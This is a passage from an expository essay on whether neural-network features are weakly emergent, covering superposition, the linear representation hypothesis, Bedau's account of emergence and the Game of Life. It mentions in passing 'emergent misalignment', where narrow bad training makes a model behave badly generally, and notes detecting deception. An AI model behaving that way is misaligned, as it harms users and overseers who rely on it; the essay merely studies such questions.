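# Weak emergence of high-level features in neural networks and its implications for interpretability

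## Features, parameters and levels of description in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets the parameters from examples, and the trained network turns inputs (an image, a stretch of text) into outputs (a label, a prediction of the next word). Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, usually describe a network by its features rather than by listing its parameters. Features are properties, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here", that the network detects in computing its output. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if the parts determine it entirely but one can derive it from them only by working through their interactions step by step. Whether the features of neural networks are weakly emergent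 is an open question.

### A small network in numbers

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a layer of two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - 1).$$

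The layer has six parameters: weights of 1 and −1 for one neuron, −1 and 1 for the other, and a bias of −1 for each. The network's output is $h_1 + h_2$. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first neuron computes −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second computes 1, so the output is 1. The values 0 and 1 are activations, numbers that the network computes for this input. A different input can change the activations but not the parameters.

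Because of the ReLU, the output is positive exactly when the inputs differ by more than 1. Without it, the two neurons would add up to −2 for any inputs.

Training usually works by gradient descent. Suppose the right output for 3 and 5 had been 2. The loss, a measure of error, is then $(1-2)^2 = 1$, and its gradient is the list of slopes that give how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The update rule is

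$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step moves the second neuron's weights from −1 and 1 to −0.94 and 1.1 and its bias from −1 to −0.98, and the output rises from 1 to 1.7. The first neuron had an activation of zero, so its slopes are zero and it stays as it was. A real training run repeats this step many thousands of times on millions or billions of parameters, and nobody chooses the values that come out. Developers specify how models learn and not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it in their survey of the field.

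Most current interpretability research concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds. Attention layers move information between positions. For each token, they compute weights over the tokens up to that point and add a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and have the form of the small network above, but with thousands of neurons instead of two. At the end, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers and about 124 million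 parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that what such a model has learned is spread over residual streams, attention, MLPs and activation vectors.

### What counts as a feature

In the small network, "the inputs differ by more than 1" is a natural candidate for a feature. It is harder to define a feature in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and does not firmly commit to any of them.

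The most permissive definition of a feature includes any function of the input. This is too broad because it doesn't distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two. A narrower definition is limited to properties that people can understand. It fits the examples researchers had found, but if AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structure, relied on a chemical regularity that no chemist had noticed, one would still want to call that regularity a feature. Elhage and colleagues instead had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear repeatedly across capable vision networks. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since checking a doubtful case would mean training the larger network.

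The definition of a feature affects whether features can emerge from a network's parameters. If any function of the input is a feature, then all networks with the same inputs have the same features, whatever their parameters. If features must be understandable, then what counts as a feature depends partly on facts about people. Under the "sufficiently large network" definition, it depends partly on facts about other networks. For a feature to be something that could emerge from a particular network's parameters, the definition must also require that the network represents the property, meaning that something inside it carries the information.

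Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that responds to it, sometimes within one paper. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a 2020 paper on vision networks, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside the network, but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content, which is the property it is about, and its vehicle, which is the internal item that carries the content. Finding out that a language model represents the language of its input identifies the content but not the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability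 Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit as possible vehicles, all of which are called "features" somewhere in the literature. It is clearest to use "feature" for the content and to name the vehicle separately.

### Directions and superposition

Researchers most often propose that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activation space. If a layer has $m$ neurons, its activations on one input are $m$ numbers, which define a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is any weighted combination of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man"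 plus "woman" lands near "queen". The way networks compute is another reason to expect linear representation. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but generally not otherwise.

It is less clear how widely the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger test. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that days of the week lie around a circle in GPT-2 small. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. *Understanding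 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly calls the strong version almost certainly false but accepts that directions approximate many features well.

Whether a network appears to represent a feature linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues review the case of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes (simple models that read a property off the activations) to tell black pieces from white, and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when they trained probes to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right.

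Single neurons are easy to find, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Sometimes this is only an effect of the choice of coordinates. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features that lie along the two axes of a plane. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although no information is lost and the feature directions are still at right angles. The axes of an MLP layer are special because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, to extract feature directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation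 of 0.3 or less, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026).

The other source of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Give them the directions

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

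which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The overlap (dot product) of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2. The activation vector is then $(2, 0)$. To read the features back, take its dot product with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and apply a ReLU. The result is 2, 0, 0, exactly right. Now let the first two features both have strength 2. The vector is $(1, \sqrt3)$ and the readout is 1, 1, 0, so the right features show up at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the vector is $(0, 0)$, the same as for an input with no features at all. No readout of any kind can recover from that.

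The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three features occurs independently on 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred inputs with any feature has more than one.

Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise through training alone. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them using a final ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more than two. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how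 much of this applies to real networks.

In a space of $m$ dimensions, only $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, the width a layer needs for a linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes that, if features are sparse enough, one layer can hold exponentially more of them than it has neurons, and later layers can still access them easily.

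### Two levels, and two hallmarks of emergence

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every parameter exactly, record every activation and rerun any input, so its workings are not hidden in the way a brain's are. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that nothing about the learning process is hidden either, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Knowing all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small does not make it evident what the model represents.

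The triangle is a small example of why individual parameters reveal very little about features. Six parameters specify its three directions. Rotating all three directions by 10 degrees changes all six parameters, but the overlaps stay at $-\tfrac12$ and every readout stays the same, because the readouts depend on how the parameters combine. Telling whether the first feature is "in French" or "mentions a dog" also requires knowing what the inputs are, which the six parameters don't specify.

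A low-level description of a neural network refers to parameters and single activations, and a high-level one refers to features, variables or algorithms. These labels depend on what is being studied, since an activation is low-level to someone studying features and high-level to an engineer studying the transistors that compute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat the choice of level as a hypothesis and test it against the behaviour they want to explain. In support, it cites work on language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. In their view, the decomposition that helps to control outputs may differ from the one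 that helps to detect deception.

Philosophers call this sort of relation between parts and wholes emergence. Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives it two hallmarks: emergent phenomena depend on underlying processes, and they are autonomous from them. Bedau notes that, stated this simply, the two can seem contradictory, like being both transparent and opaque. A tornado, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, shows how something can have both. It could not exist without the matter that composes it, but it does not need any particular bits of dust, and people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

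Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" in two senses distinct from weak emergence. They apply it to abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow, the topic of *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They also use "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general.

Dependence is the easier hallmark of emergence to establish in a neural network. The parameters and the input together determine every activation, and therefore every direction and how far the activations extend along it. A feature's content also depends on what the inputs represent.

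The disagreements are about autonomy, partly because the word has more than one meaning. For Bedau, weakly emergent phenomena are autonomous because they are hard to derive from the parts. For others, autonomy is multiple realisation, which means that different low-level arrangements can produce the same high-level property. A system can have either kind of autonomy without the other. For example, infinitely many settings of six parameters produce the triangle of features, but anyone can derive its geometry from any one of those settings by calculating three dot products.

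## What weak emergence means and how to tell when it is present

The geometry of the feature triangle can be derived from the parameters in so few steps that it is not weakly emergent. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) offered the term as a precise version of what researchers on complex systems, including neural networks, already meant by "emergent". He developed it further in papers in 2002 and 2008.

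### Nominal, strong and weak emergence

A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. Fluidity is an example, since a cup of water can be fluid but a single water molecule cannot. This definition is too broad to be interesting on its own, because it includes properties that are easy to derive from the parts. Being a circle is nominally emergent because no single point has a shape, but anyone who knows that a figure consists of all the points at a given distance from a centre can immediately conclude that it is a circle. Bedau calls such properties resultant.

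Strong emergence requires far more than weak emergence, because a strongly emergent property depends on the parts but has causal powers that do not come from theirs, and those powers can affect the parts. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. In 1997 he observed that its defenders kept citing the same papers, then about 25 years old, by Roger Sperry on consciousness and Michael Polanyi on embryonic cells.

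Weak emergence lies between the two. In the 1997 definition, a high-level state of a system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the system's low-level rule and its external conditions "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters the system from outside, and the outcomes of any chance events. Simulating the system means applying the rule to all the parts, then repeatedly to the result, to see whether the high-level state appears. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) puts the same idea in terms of explanation. A weakly emergent property can be explained in terms of the parts, but nobody can compress the explanation, because it has to trace the web of local causes step by step.

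Simulation is always available in the systems Bedau has in mind, so the important word in the definition is "only". Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, a critique of Bedau's account, has an example that shows what a shortcut looks like. A bacterium divides in two, each of the two divides again, and none of them dies. A program that imitates this process adds one bacterium for every existing one in each generation. Over $n$ generations it performs

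$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

additions. A better program doubles the total once per generation, which takes $n$ steps. A third computes $2^n$ by repeated squaring, skips most of the generations and takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For 20 generations, the three programs need 1,048,575 additions, 20 doublings and 5 multiplications. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation can reach its result with essentially less work than the process itself. Bedau treats this as the same thing as weak emergence.

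Whether something is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. The position of an ideal pendulum at time $t$ is $A\cos(\omega t)$, where $A$ is the size of the swing and $\omega$ its angular frequency, so we can calculate it without following the earlier swings. Nobody had this formula before the invention of trigonometry, but on Bedau's account the pendulum's position was not weakly emergent then either. If someone found a comparable formula for the ball in a pinball machine, it would show that the ball's position had never been weakly emergent. Computing speed doesn't matter either. Bedau imagines a supercalculator that never makes mistakes and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human, but even it would need a simulation to derive weakly emergent behavior.

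A property could be weakly emergent from one lower level but not from another, though Bedau says that in his experience this is just an abstract possibility. Weak emergence comes in degrees. In the central case, the only way to derive the property is by a simulation that is finite and feasible. Bedau counts a property as less emergent if a shortcut exists in principle but is impractical, and as more emergent if even the simulation would be infeasible or infinitely long.

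### The Game of Life

Bedau's main examples are cellular automata. Each consists of an infinite grid of square cells that are alive or dead, and a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Everything that happens on the grid follows from the rule and the starting pattern.

The following two cellular automata have no weakly emergent properties. Under the first rule, which Bedau calls All Life, every cell is alive at the next step whatever came before. Under the second, Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square $2t+1$ cells wide after $t$ steps, so one multiplication gives the number of living cells at step 1,103, which is $2{,}207^2 = 4{,}870{,}849$.

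The rule of John Conway's Game of Life is only slightly more complicated. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The behaviour of some patterns is easy to work out. In a two-by-two block, every cell has three living neighbours and no outside cell has more than two, so the block never changes. Unchanging patterns like this are called still lifes. In a row of three, called a blinker, the end cells die and the cells on either side of the middle one come alive, so the row flips between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

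The R pentomino also has just five cells. Its first step looks like this:

```
step 0      step 1

. # #       # # #
# # .       # . .
. # .       # # .
```

The R pentomino's middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, the other four cells survive, and two dead cells with three living neighbours come alive. The pattern then spreads irregularly, leaving debris behind and sending out gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down at step 1,103. Apart from the gliders that have left, only still lifes and blinkers remain, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts the end of the R pentomino's growth as weakly emergent.

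The same property can be weakly emergent in one pattern and not in another. To find out whether a random pattern will produce a glider within 100 steps, one generally has to run the automaton. But one can easily tell without running it that an empty grid, or a few blocks and blinkers spread far apart, will not produce one.

Proving that a property is weakly emergent is much harder than finding good candidates. Conway showed that gliders, which can carry signals, can be arranged into a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any algorithm. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem therefore implies that no single algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But this does not show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof for the R pentomino, but he argues that claims of weak emergence can have strong empirical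 support without proof. That seems fair, but the support consists largely of people's failure to find a shortcut, so its strength depends on how well they have searched. Claims of weak emergence will usually remain provisional, because finding a single shortcut would refute them.

### Laws that people learn by watching

Small changes to the rule of the Game of Life produce automata that are much easier to predict. In 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, whether or not the cell is alive. In 2-2 Life, the number is two. Bedau ran all three automata from the same random start, a 50-by-50 square of cells, 30% of them alive. The Game of Life took more than 700 steps to settle and left more than sixty still lifes and blinkers. 3-3 Life collapsed within 14 steps to seven small patterns, one fixed and six oscillating. 2-2 Life produced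 a chaotic "slime" of living and dead cells, which more than quadrupled in size by step 100 and kept spreading.

According to Bedau, other starting patterns in 3-3 Life collapse in the same way, and almost all of those in 2-2 Life produce slime. After watching a few runs of 3-3 Life, one can confidently predict that the next pattern will not grow forever. The absence of growth there might therefore seem not to be weakly emergent.

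Bedau rejects this conclusion. People know the law of collapse from experience, just as they know that a rock can break a window. A derivation in his sense starts from the low-level facts alone and reaches its result with certainty, so a generalisation from past runs cannot be one of its steps. A proof of the law from the rule, however, would be a shortcut. Even with such a proof, finding exactly which small patterns survive from a given start might take a simulation.

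Weakly emergent properties can therefore be easy to predict. Bedau's definition rules out deriving them from the parts by a shortcut, but someone who watches the whole system may still find laws for it. In 2-2 and 3-3 Life, such a law is easy to find.

### Accidental gliders and glider guns

Suppose an irregular mass of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders along the same path. The only explanation is the combined history of all the cells involved, since no fact about the mass as a whole explains it. People have to simulate the mass because its interactions are too complex for any other method, but they would find no high-level structure in it. Bedau calls this kind of autonomy merely epistemological.

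A glider gun can emit the same six gliders. A gun is a pattern that repeats a fixed cycle and releases a glider each time, and one of Bedau's guns does so every 46 steps. The histories of the individual cells also explain this stream, but a simpler explanation is that the pattern is a gun and guns emit gliders at regular intervals. This explanation covers cases that the cell histories leave out. If other gliders had destroyed the first six, the gun would have made more. If different cells had formed the same type of gun, they would have produced the same stream. One can even predict the behavior of a single cell from the gun's timing and direction, without knowing how the gun is built. For example, a certain cell in the gliders' path is alive for 4 steps as each one passes and dead for the next 42.

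The gun has robust explanatory autonomy, meaning that the high-level explanation holds across many different low-level arrangements. This is possible because guns are multiply realised, so patterns that are built differently all count as guns and behave alike. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have long used multiple realisation to defend the independence of the "special sciences", such as psychology and economics, from physics. Bedau's everyday example is a transit strike that puts so many extra cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. One could explain the delay by tracing how each car came to block the next, but that account would miss that everyone would still have been late if the cars had been different ones, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level.

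Bedau's claim about guns can look circular, because he considers only changes to the cells that leave a gun in place, and many changes would destroy it. The claim still has content, because guns with quite different cells behave alike. Slime and traffic jams are stronger cases. In 2-2 Life, for example, almost any change to the starting pattern still leads to slime. Explanatory autonomy always holds across some range of changes and not others, so a claim to have found it is informative only if it states that range.

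### Shortcuts and self-contained descriptions

The examples so far differ in two respects. The first is whether there is a shortcut for deriving the high-level property from the low level. The second is whether the high level has a self-contained description, meaning one in which the current high-level state is enough to predict the next. All four combinations of these two features occur.

| | Self-contained high-level description | No self-contained high-level description |
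|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut from the low level** | The width of the square in Spreading Life | The number of living cells in a sparse scatter of small patterns in the Game of Life |
| **No known shortcut from the low level** | The stream from a glider gun; the slime in 2-2 Life | The accidental stream of six gliders |

The square in Spreading Life grows two cells wider at every step, so its current width is enough to predict its next width. The formula $2t+1$ also gives the width at any time $t$ directly from the rule.

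The top right entry of the table covers properties that are easy to derive but have no simple laws of their own. The number of living cells in the Game of Life can be such a property. If a pattern has three living cells in a row, the next step also has three. If they form an L, the next step has four, because the missing corner comes alive and completes a block. If they are far apart, the next step has none. The count alone therefore does not determine the next count. But if we know which small patterns are on the grid and they are far enough apart, we can work out each pattern's future once and add up the results for any later time. The number of patterns of each kind would be a much better high-level description than the number of cells, so whether a self-contained description exists depends on which high-level quantities we are willing to consider.

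In the bottom left cell, someone who doesn't recognise a glider gun has to run it through a full cycle to discover what it does. After that, anyone can predict its output from the rule "one glider every 46 steps" alone. The accidental stream has no such rule, so knowing that the mass has emitted six gliders gives no grounds for expecting a seventh.

A property is weakly emergent if it falls anywhere in the bottom row. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that this definition is too broad. Many states of the Game of Life can be derived only by simulation but are patternless noise, which doesn't seem emergent. Berenstain would also require a high-level state to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list. A checkerboard of 144 cells is compressible because a one-line instruction can reproduce it, but a typical random grid of the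 same size is not.

The extra condition excludes pure noise but very little else. Six identical gliders in a line are highly compressible, so the accidental stream passes the test even though it has no high-level explanation. The test fails here because compressibility is a property of a state at one time, whereas a self-contained description covers how one state leads to the next. Berenstain comes closer to the latter by borrowing a further condition from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who hold that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it extends to cases nobody has yet observed. Many curves fit past share prices, for example, but an investor wants one that also fits next month's. Bedau instead keeps the broad definition, accepts that most weak emergence is uninteresting, and treats finding the exceptions as the job of complexity science.

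### Other meanings of weak emergence

Other philosophers use the term differently. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths from the low level even in principle. A phenomenon can be unexpected even when there is a shortcut for deriving it. For example, a single bacterium has over a trillion descendants after 40 generations, which many people would find surprising, but the derivation takes one line. The slime in 2-2 Life has no such shortcut, yet someone who has seen it before would expect it.

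Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defines both kinds of emergence by causal powers, meaning what a feature enables its bearer to bring about. A strongly emergent feature has at least one power that its low-level base lacks. A weakly emergent feature has some of the base's powers, but not all of them, and no others. Thirst might share with a certain brain state the power to make someone reach for a glass of water, while the brain state would also have powers that thirst as such lacks, such as producing a particular trace on a scanner. On this view, the feature is distinct from its base because its powers are a proper subset of the base's. How hard the feature is to derive doesn't matter, so a property could be weakly emergent in Wilson's sense even if there is an easy shortcut for deriving it.

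### Is it only in the mind?

Wilson classes "predictability, but only by simulation" among the epistemic criteria for emergence, those that concern knowledge. According to Berenstain, Wilson has also objected elsewhere that a property can be hard to derive and still be nothing over and above the parts, so being hard to derive cannot establish that it is really independent of them. Bedau addressed similar worries in 2008, including that people call something emergent only because they don't yet know its simple explanation, and that "complex" only means complex for human beings. He answers that weak emergence consists in a certain kind of complexity in the network of causes itself, which is there whether or not anyone tries to explain it.

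Berenstain supports Bedau with an analogy from mathematics. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers so that none is left over. Because this limit holds for every possible reasoner, however clever, it is a fact about the numbers. Berenstain argues that the absence of a shortcut is likewise a fact about the system.

This is a good reply to the charge that weak emergence depends on the observer. It doesn't fully answer Wilson, because a fact can be the same for all observers without adding anything to what exists. The dispute matters a great deal in metaphysics, but someone who wants to know whether high-level properties can be read off the parts only needs the answer to be objective.

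### What counts as a simulation?

Bedau's definition is only as clear as the notion of simulation, and even his favourite example does not fit it neatly. The R pentomino runs on an infinite grid, so nobody updates every cell. People ignore the empty regions, because a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. The run also cannot show by itself that growth has stopped for good. Someone has to notice that only still lifes, blinkers and departing gliders remain at step 1,103, and then reason that these will continue in the same way forever. The derivation is therefore mostly simulation, with some ordinary mathematics at the end.

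Slightly faster methods also exist. A cell's state two steps from now depends only on the 25 cells in the five-by-five square around it, so a table with an entry for each of the $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible squares would let us advance the automaton two steps at a time. This halves the number of steps, but it would be strange to say that it eliminates weak emergence.

A natural response is to check how the work grows as one predicts further ahead. With the table, predicting twice as far ahead still takes twice as many steps, while the formula for Spreading Life takes one multiplication no matter how far ahead one predicts. Bedau adopts a similar idea from research on chaos, where the effort of deriving a system's behaviour is roughly proportional to how far ahead one goes. The criterion works well for questions about a system at arbitrary times. It is harder to apply to a single fact,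 such as the end of the R pentomino's growth, because there is no series of longer and longer predictions to compare.

Paul Hovda has tried to measure weak emergence by the amount of computation a derivation needs. He concedes that the result may depend on the choice of formal language and on what counts as a step. The notion of weak emergence seems clear at the extremes but vague in between. A claim about an intermediate case should at least specify the low-level rule, the question and the kind of derivation it rules out.

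### Irreducible but predictable

Tabatabaei Ghomi accepts for the sake of argument that many processes are computationally irreducible, but argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Wolfram never defined irreducibility exactly, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several interpretations.

On one reading, irreducibility is a case of the halting problem, so no single algorithm works for every starting state. A collection of algorithms might still cover most of the states people care about. On another reading, a process is irreducible if no algorithm has a better growth rate. But a better growth rate guarantees an advantage only in the long run. In the bacteria example, adding the new bacteria one at a time is faster than an inefficient version of the doubling program until about the tenth generation. A third reading is based on NP-hard problems, which have no known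 exact method that stays practical as the problem grows. Approximate answers are often quick to find and good enough to use.

Discarding detail can also make a system easier to predict. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied automata made of a single row of cells and found that some supposedly irreducible ones follow a much simpler rule once neighbouring cells are merged into blocks. One of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples is Rule 110, which can act as a universal computer. After merging, it may behave like Rule 0, which makes every cell blank and is predictable only because it leaves hardly any information.

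Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If "derivable" means derivable with perfect accuracy, then every natural phenomenon is weakly emergent, because no real prediction is perfect. If good approximations count, then irreducibility no longer guarantees that a simulation is necessary. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that Philippe Huneman's version of weak emergence doesn't solve the problem. It also requires stable high-level regularities, so an emergent process is irreducible in full detail but predictable at a higher level. Irreducibility, he argues, would still fail to separate emergent phenomena from any others. He finds it more promising to rank phenomena by how much detail one has to discard before they become predictable, but he doubts that anyone can turn this into an objective measure.

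The argument is convincing as a warning against inferring unpredictability from weak emergence. That inference already fails in Bedau's own account of 3-3 Life, where the collapse is both weakly emergent and easy to foresee. The objection that requiring perfect accuracy makes everything emergent is less convincing outside the natural sciences. Perfect accuracy is an ordinary requirement for a cellular automaton, because its rule and starting state are known exactly. The strict standard separates Spreading Life, which has an exact shortcut, from the Game of Life, which generally has none as far as anyone knows. It can draw the same distinction for any system whose rules and starting state are available in full, including a trained neural network.

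## Whether the features of a neural network are weakly emergent

Bedau's definition covers a particular high-level state of a particular system with a particular rule. To apply it to the features of a neural network, we first have to decide which process the features might emerge from. At least three processes are candidates: a single forward pass, in which the network turns one input into one output; the generation of a long text, which takes a forward pass for every new token; and training, which sets the parameters.

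| Process | Parts | Rule | External conditions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward pass** | Activations | Compute each layer from the one before, using the trained parameters | The input | Fixed by the number of layers |
| **Text generation** | Tokens and activations | Run a forward pass, pick a token, add it to the text | The prompt and any random draws | No fixed limit |
| **Training** | Parameters | Take a gradient descent step | The initial parameters and the training examples, in order | Often many thousands of steps |

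### A forward pass, a long text and a training run

For a plain ReLU network, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule of the forward pass as

$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $V_i$ lists the activations of layer $i$, and $W_i$ and $B_i$ are its weights and biases. Applying this rule layer by layer is a simulation in Bedau's sense, with layers in place of moments in time. But the Game of Life has one short rule for all cells and all steps, whereas every layer of a network has its own weights. Most of the information that determines the result is therefore in the rule and not in the starting state. A forward pass is also short. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and it makes no sense to ask what it would do at layer 1,000. Effort that grows with how far ahead one looks, the usual sign of weak emergence, can't show up in a process of fixed length.

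Text generation has no fixed length. After each forward pass, a program picks the next token, usually partly at random, and the longer text becomes the next input. Chance events count as external conditions, so a derivation can take the random draws as given. The derivation is still long because each token depends on the ones before it. One forward pass over existing text gives a feature's value at every position, but if the model must first generate the text, finding the value at the 500th token takes about 500 passes, one after another. Engineers can speed this up by having a smaller model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Like the table that advances the Game of Life two steps at a time, this doesn't change how the work grows with the number of steps.

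Some texts have shortcuts. Suppose the program always picks the highest-scoring token and the model takes only the last 1,024 tokens as input, the limit for GPT-2 small. Once the same 1,024 tokens fill this window a second time, the text will repeat forever, and the rest is as predictable as a blinker. If nothing stops the program, every text eventually reaches such a loop, because the number of possible windows is finite. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about $10^{4814}$ possible windows, so this doesn't help predict when the loop will start. For an ordinary prompt, the only known exact way to find out what a feature will do 500 tokens ahead is to generate the text. Of the three processes, text generation is the most like the R pentomino.

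Training also repeats a single rule many times. Researchers can inspect the rule, the data and the starting parameters, so the definition is easy to apply. It is much harder to tell whether following the steps is the only way to derive the result.

### Three claims about one feature

Someone who calls a language model's "in French" feature weakly emergent might be talking about the feature's value on one sentence, the fact that a certain direction represents French on all inputs, or the fact that training produced such a direction.

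A feature's value on one sentence is the easiest to derive. One runs the network up to the relevant layer and takes a dot product. A full pass through GPT-2 small takes about 85 million multiplications by weights for each token, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. There may be no essentially shorter derivation, although one of the methods for estimating outputs directly from the weights might provide one. If there is none, the value is technically weakly emergent, but this is a very mild case. It is more like deriving the R pentomino's state after 12 steps than deriving whether it grows forever. Bedau notes, however, that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey, and this is certainly true of 85 million multiplications.

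One forward pass can't settle a claim about all inputs, because it covers only one of them. Such a claim fits Bedau's notion of a weakly emergent law, which holds across a range of starting conditions and can be derived only by simulating many of them. There are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten GPT-2 tokens, so nobody can check them all. Researchers instead test a direction on a few thousand sentences and generalise. As with the collapse of patterns in 3-3 Life, this can justify great confidence but isn't a derivation. A derivation would also need a definition of "in French" that applies to strings of tokens, and the parameters don't supply one.

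To show that training will produce the feature, one has to derive its direction from the initial parameters, the data and the learning rule, without being given the trained parameters. Someone could have a complete shortcut for reading features off trained parameters and still not know how to predict which features a training run will produce.

### Linear layers and ReLUs

A network without ReLUs shows what a shortcut for all inputs looks like. Take two layers with no biases and the weights

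$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the first layer gives $(3, 1)$ and the second gives $(3, 10)$. The product matrix gives $(3, 10)$ in one step. It also makes facts about all inputs easy to see, for example that the second output minus three times the first always equals $x_2$.

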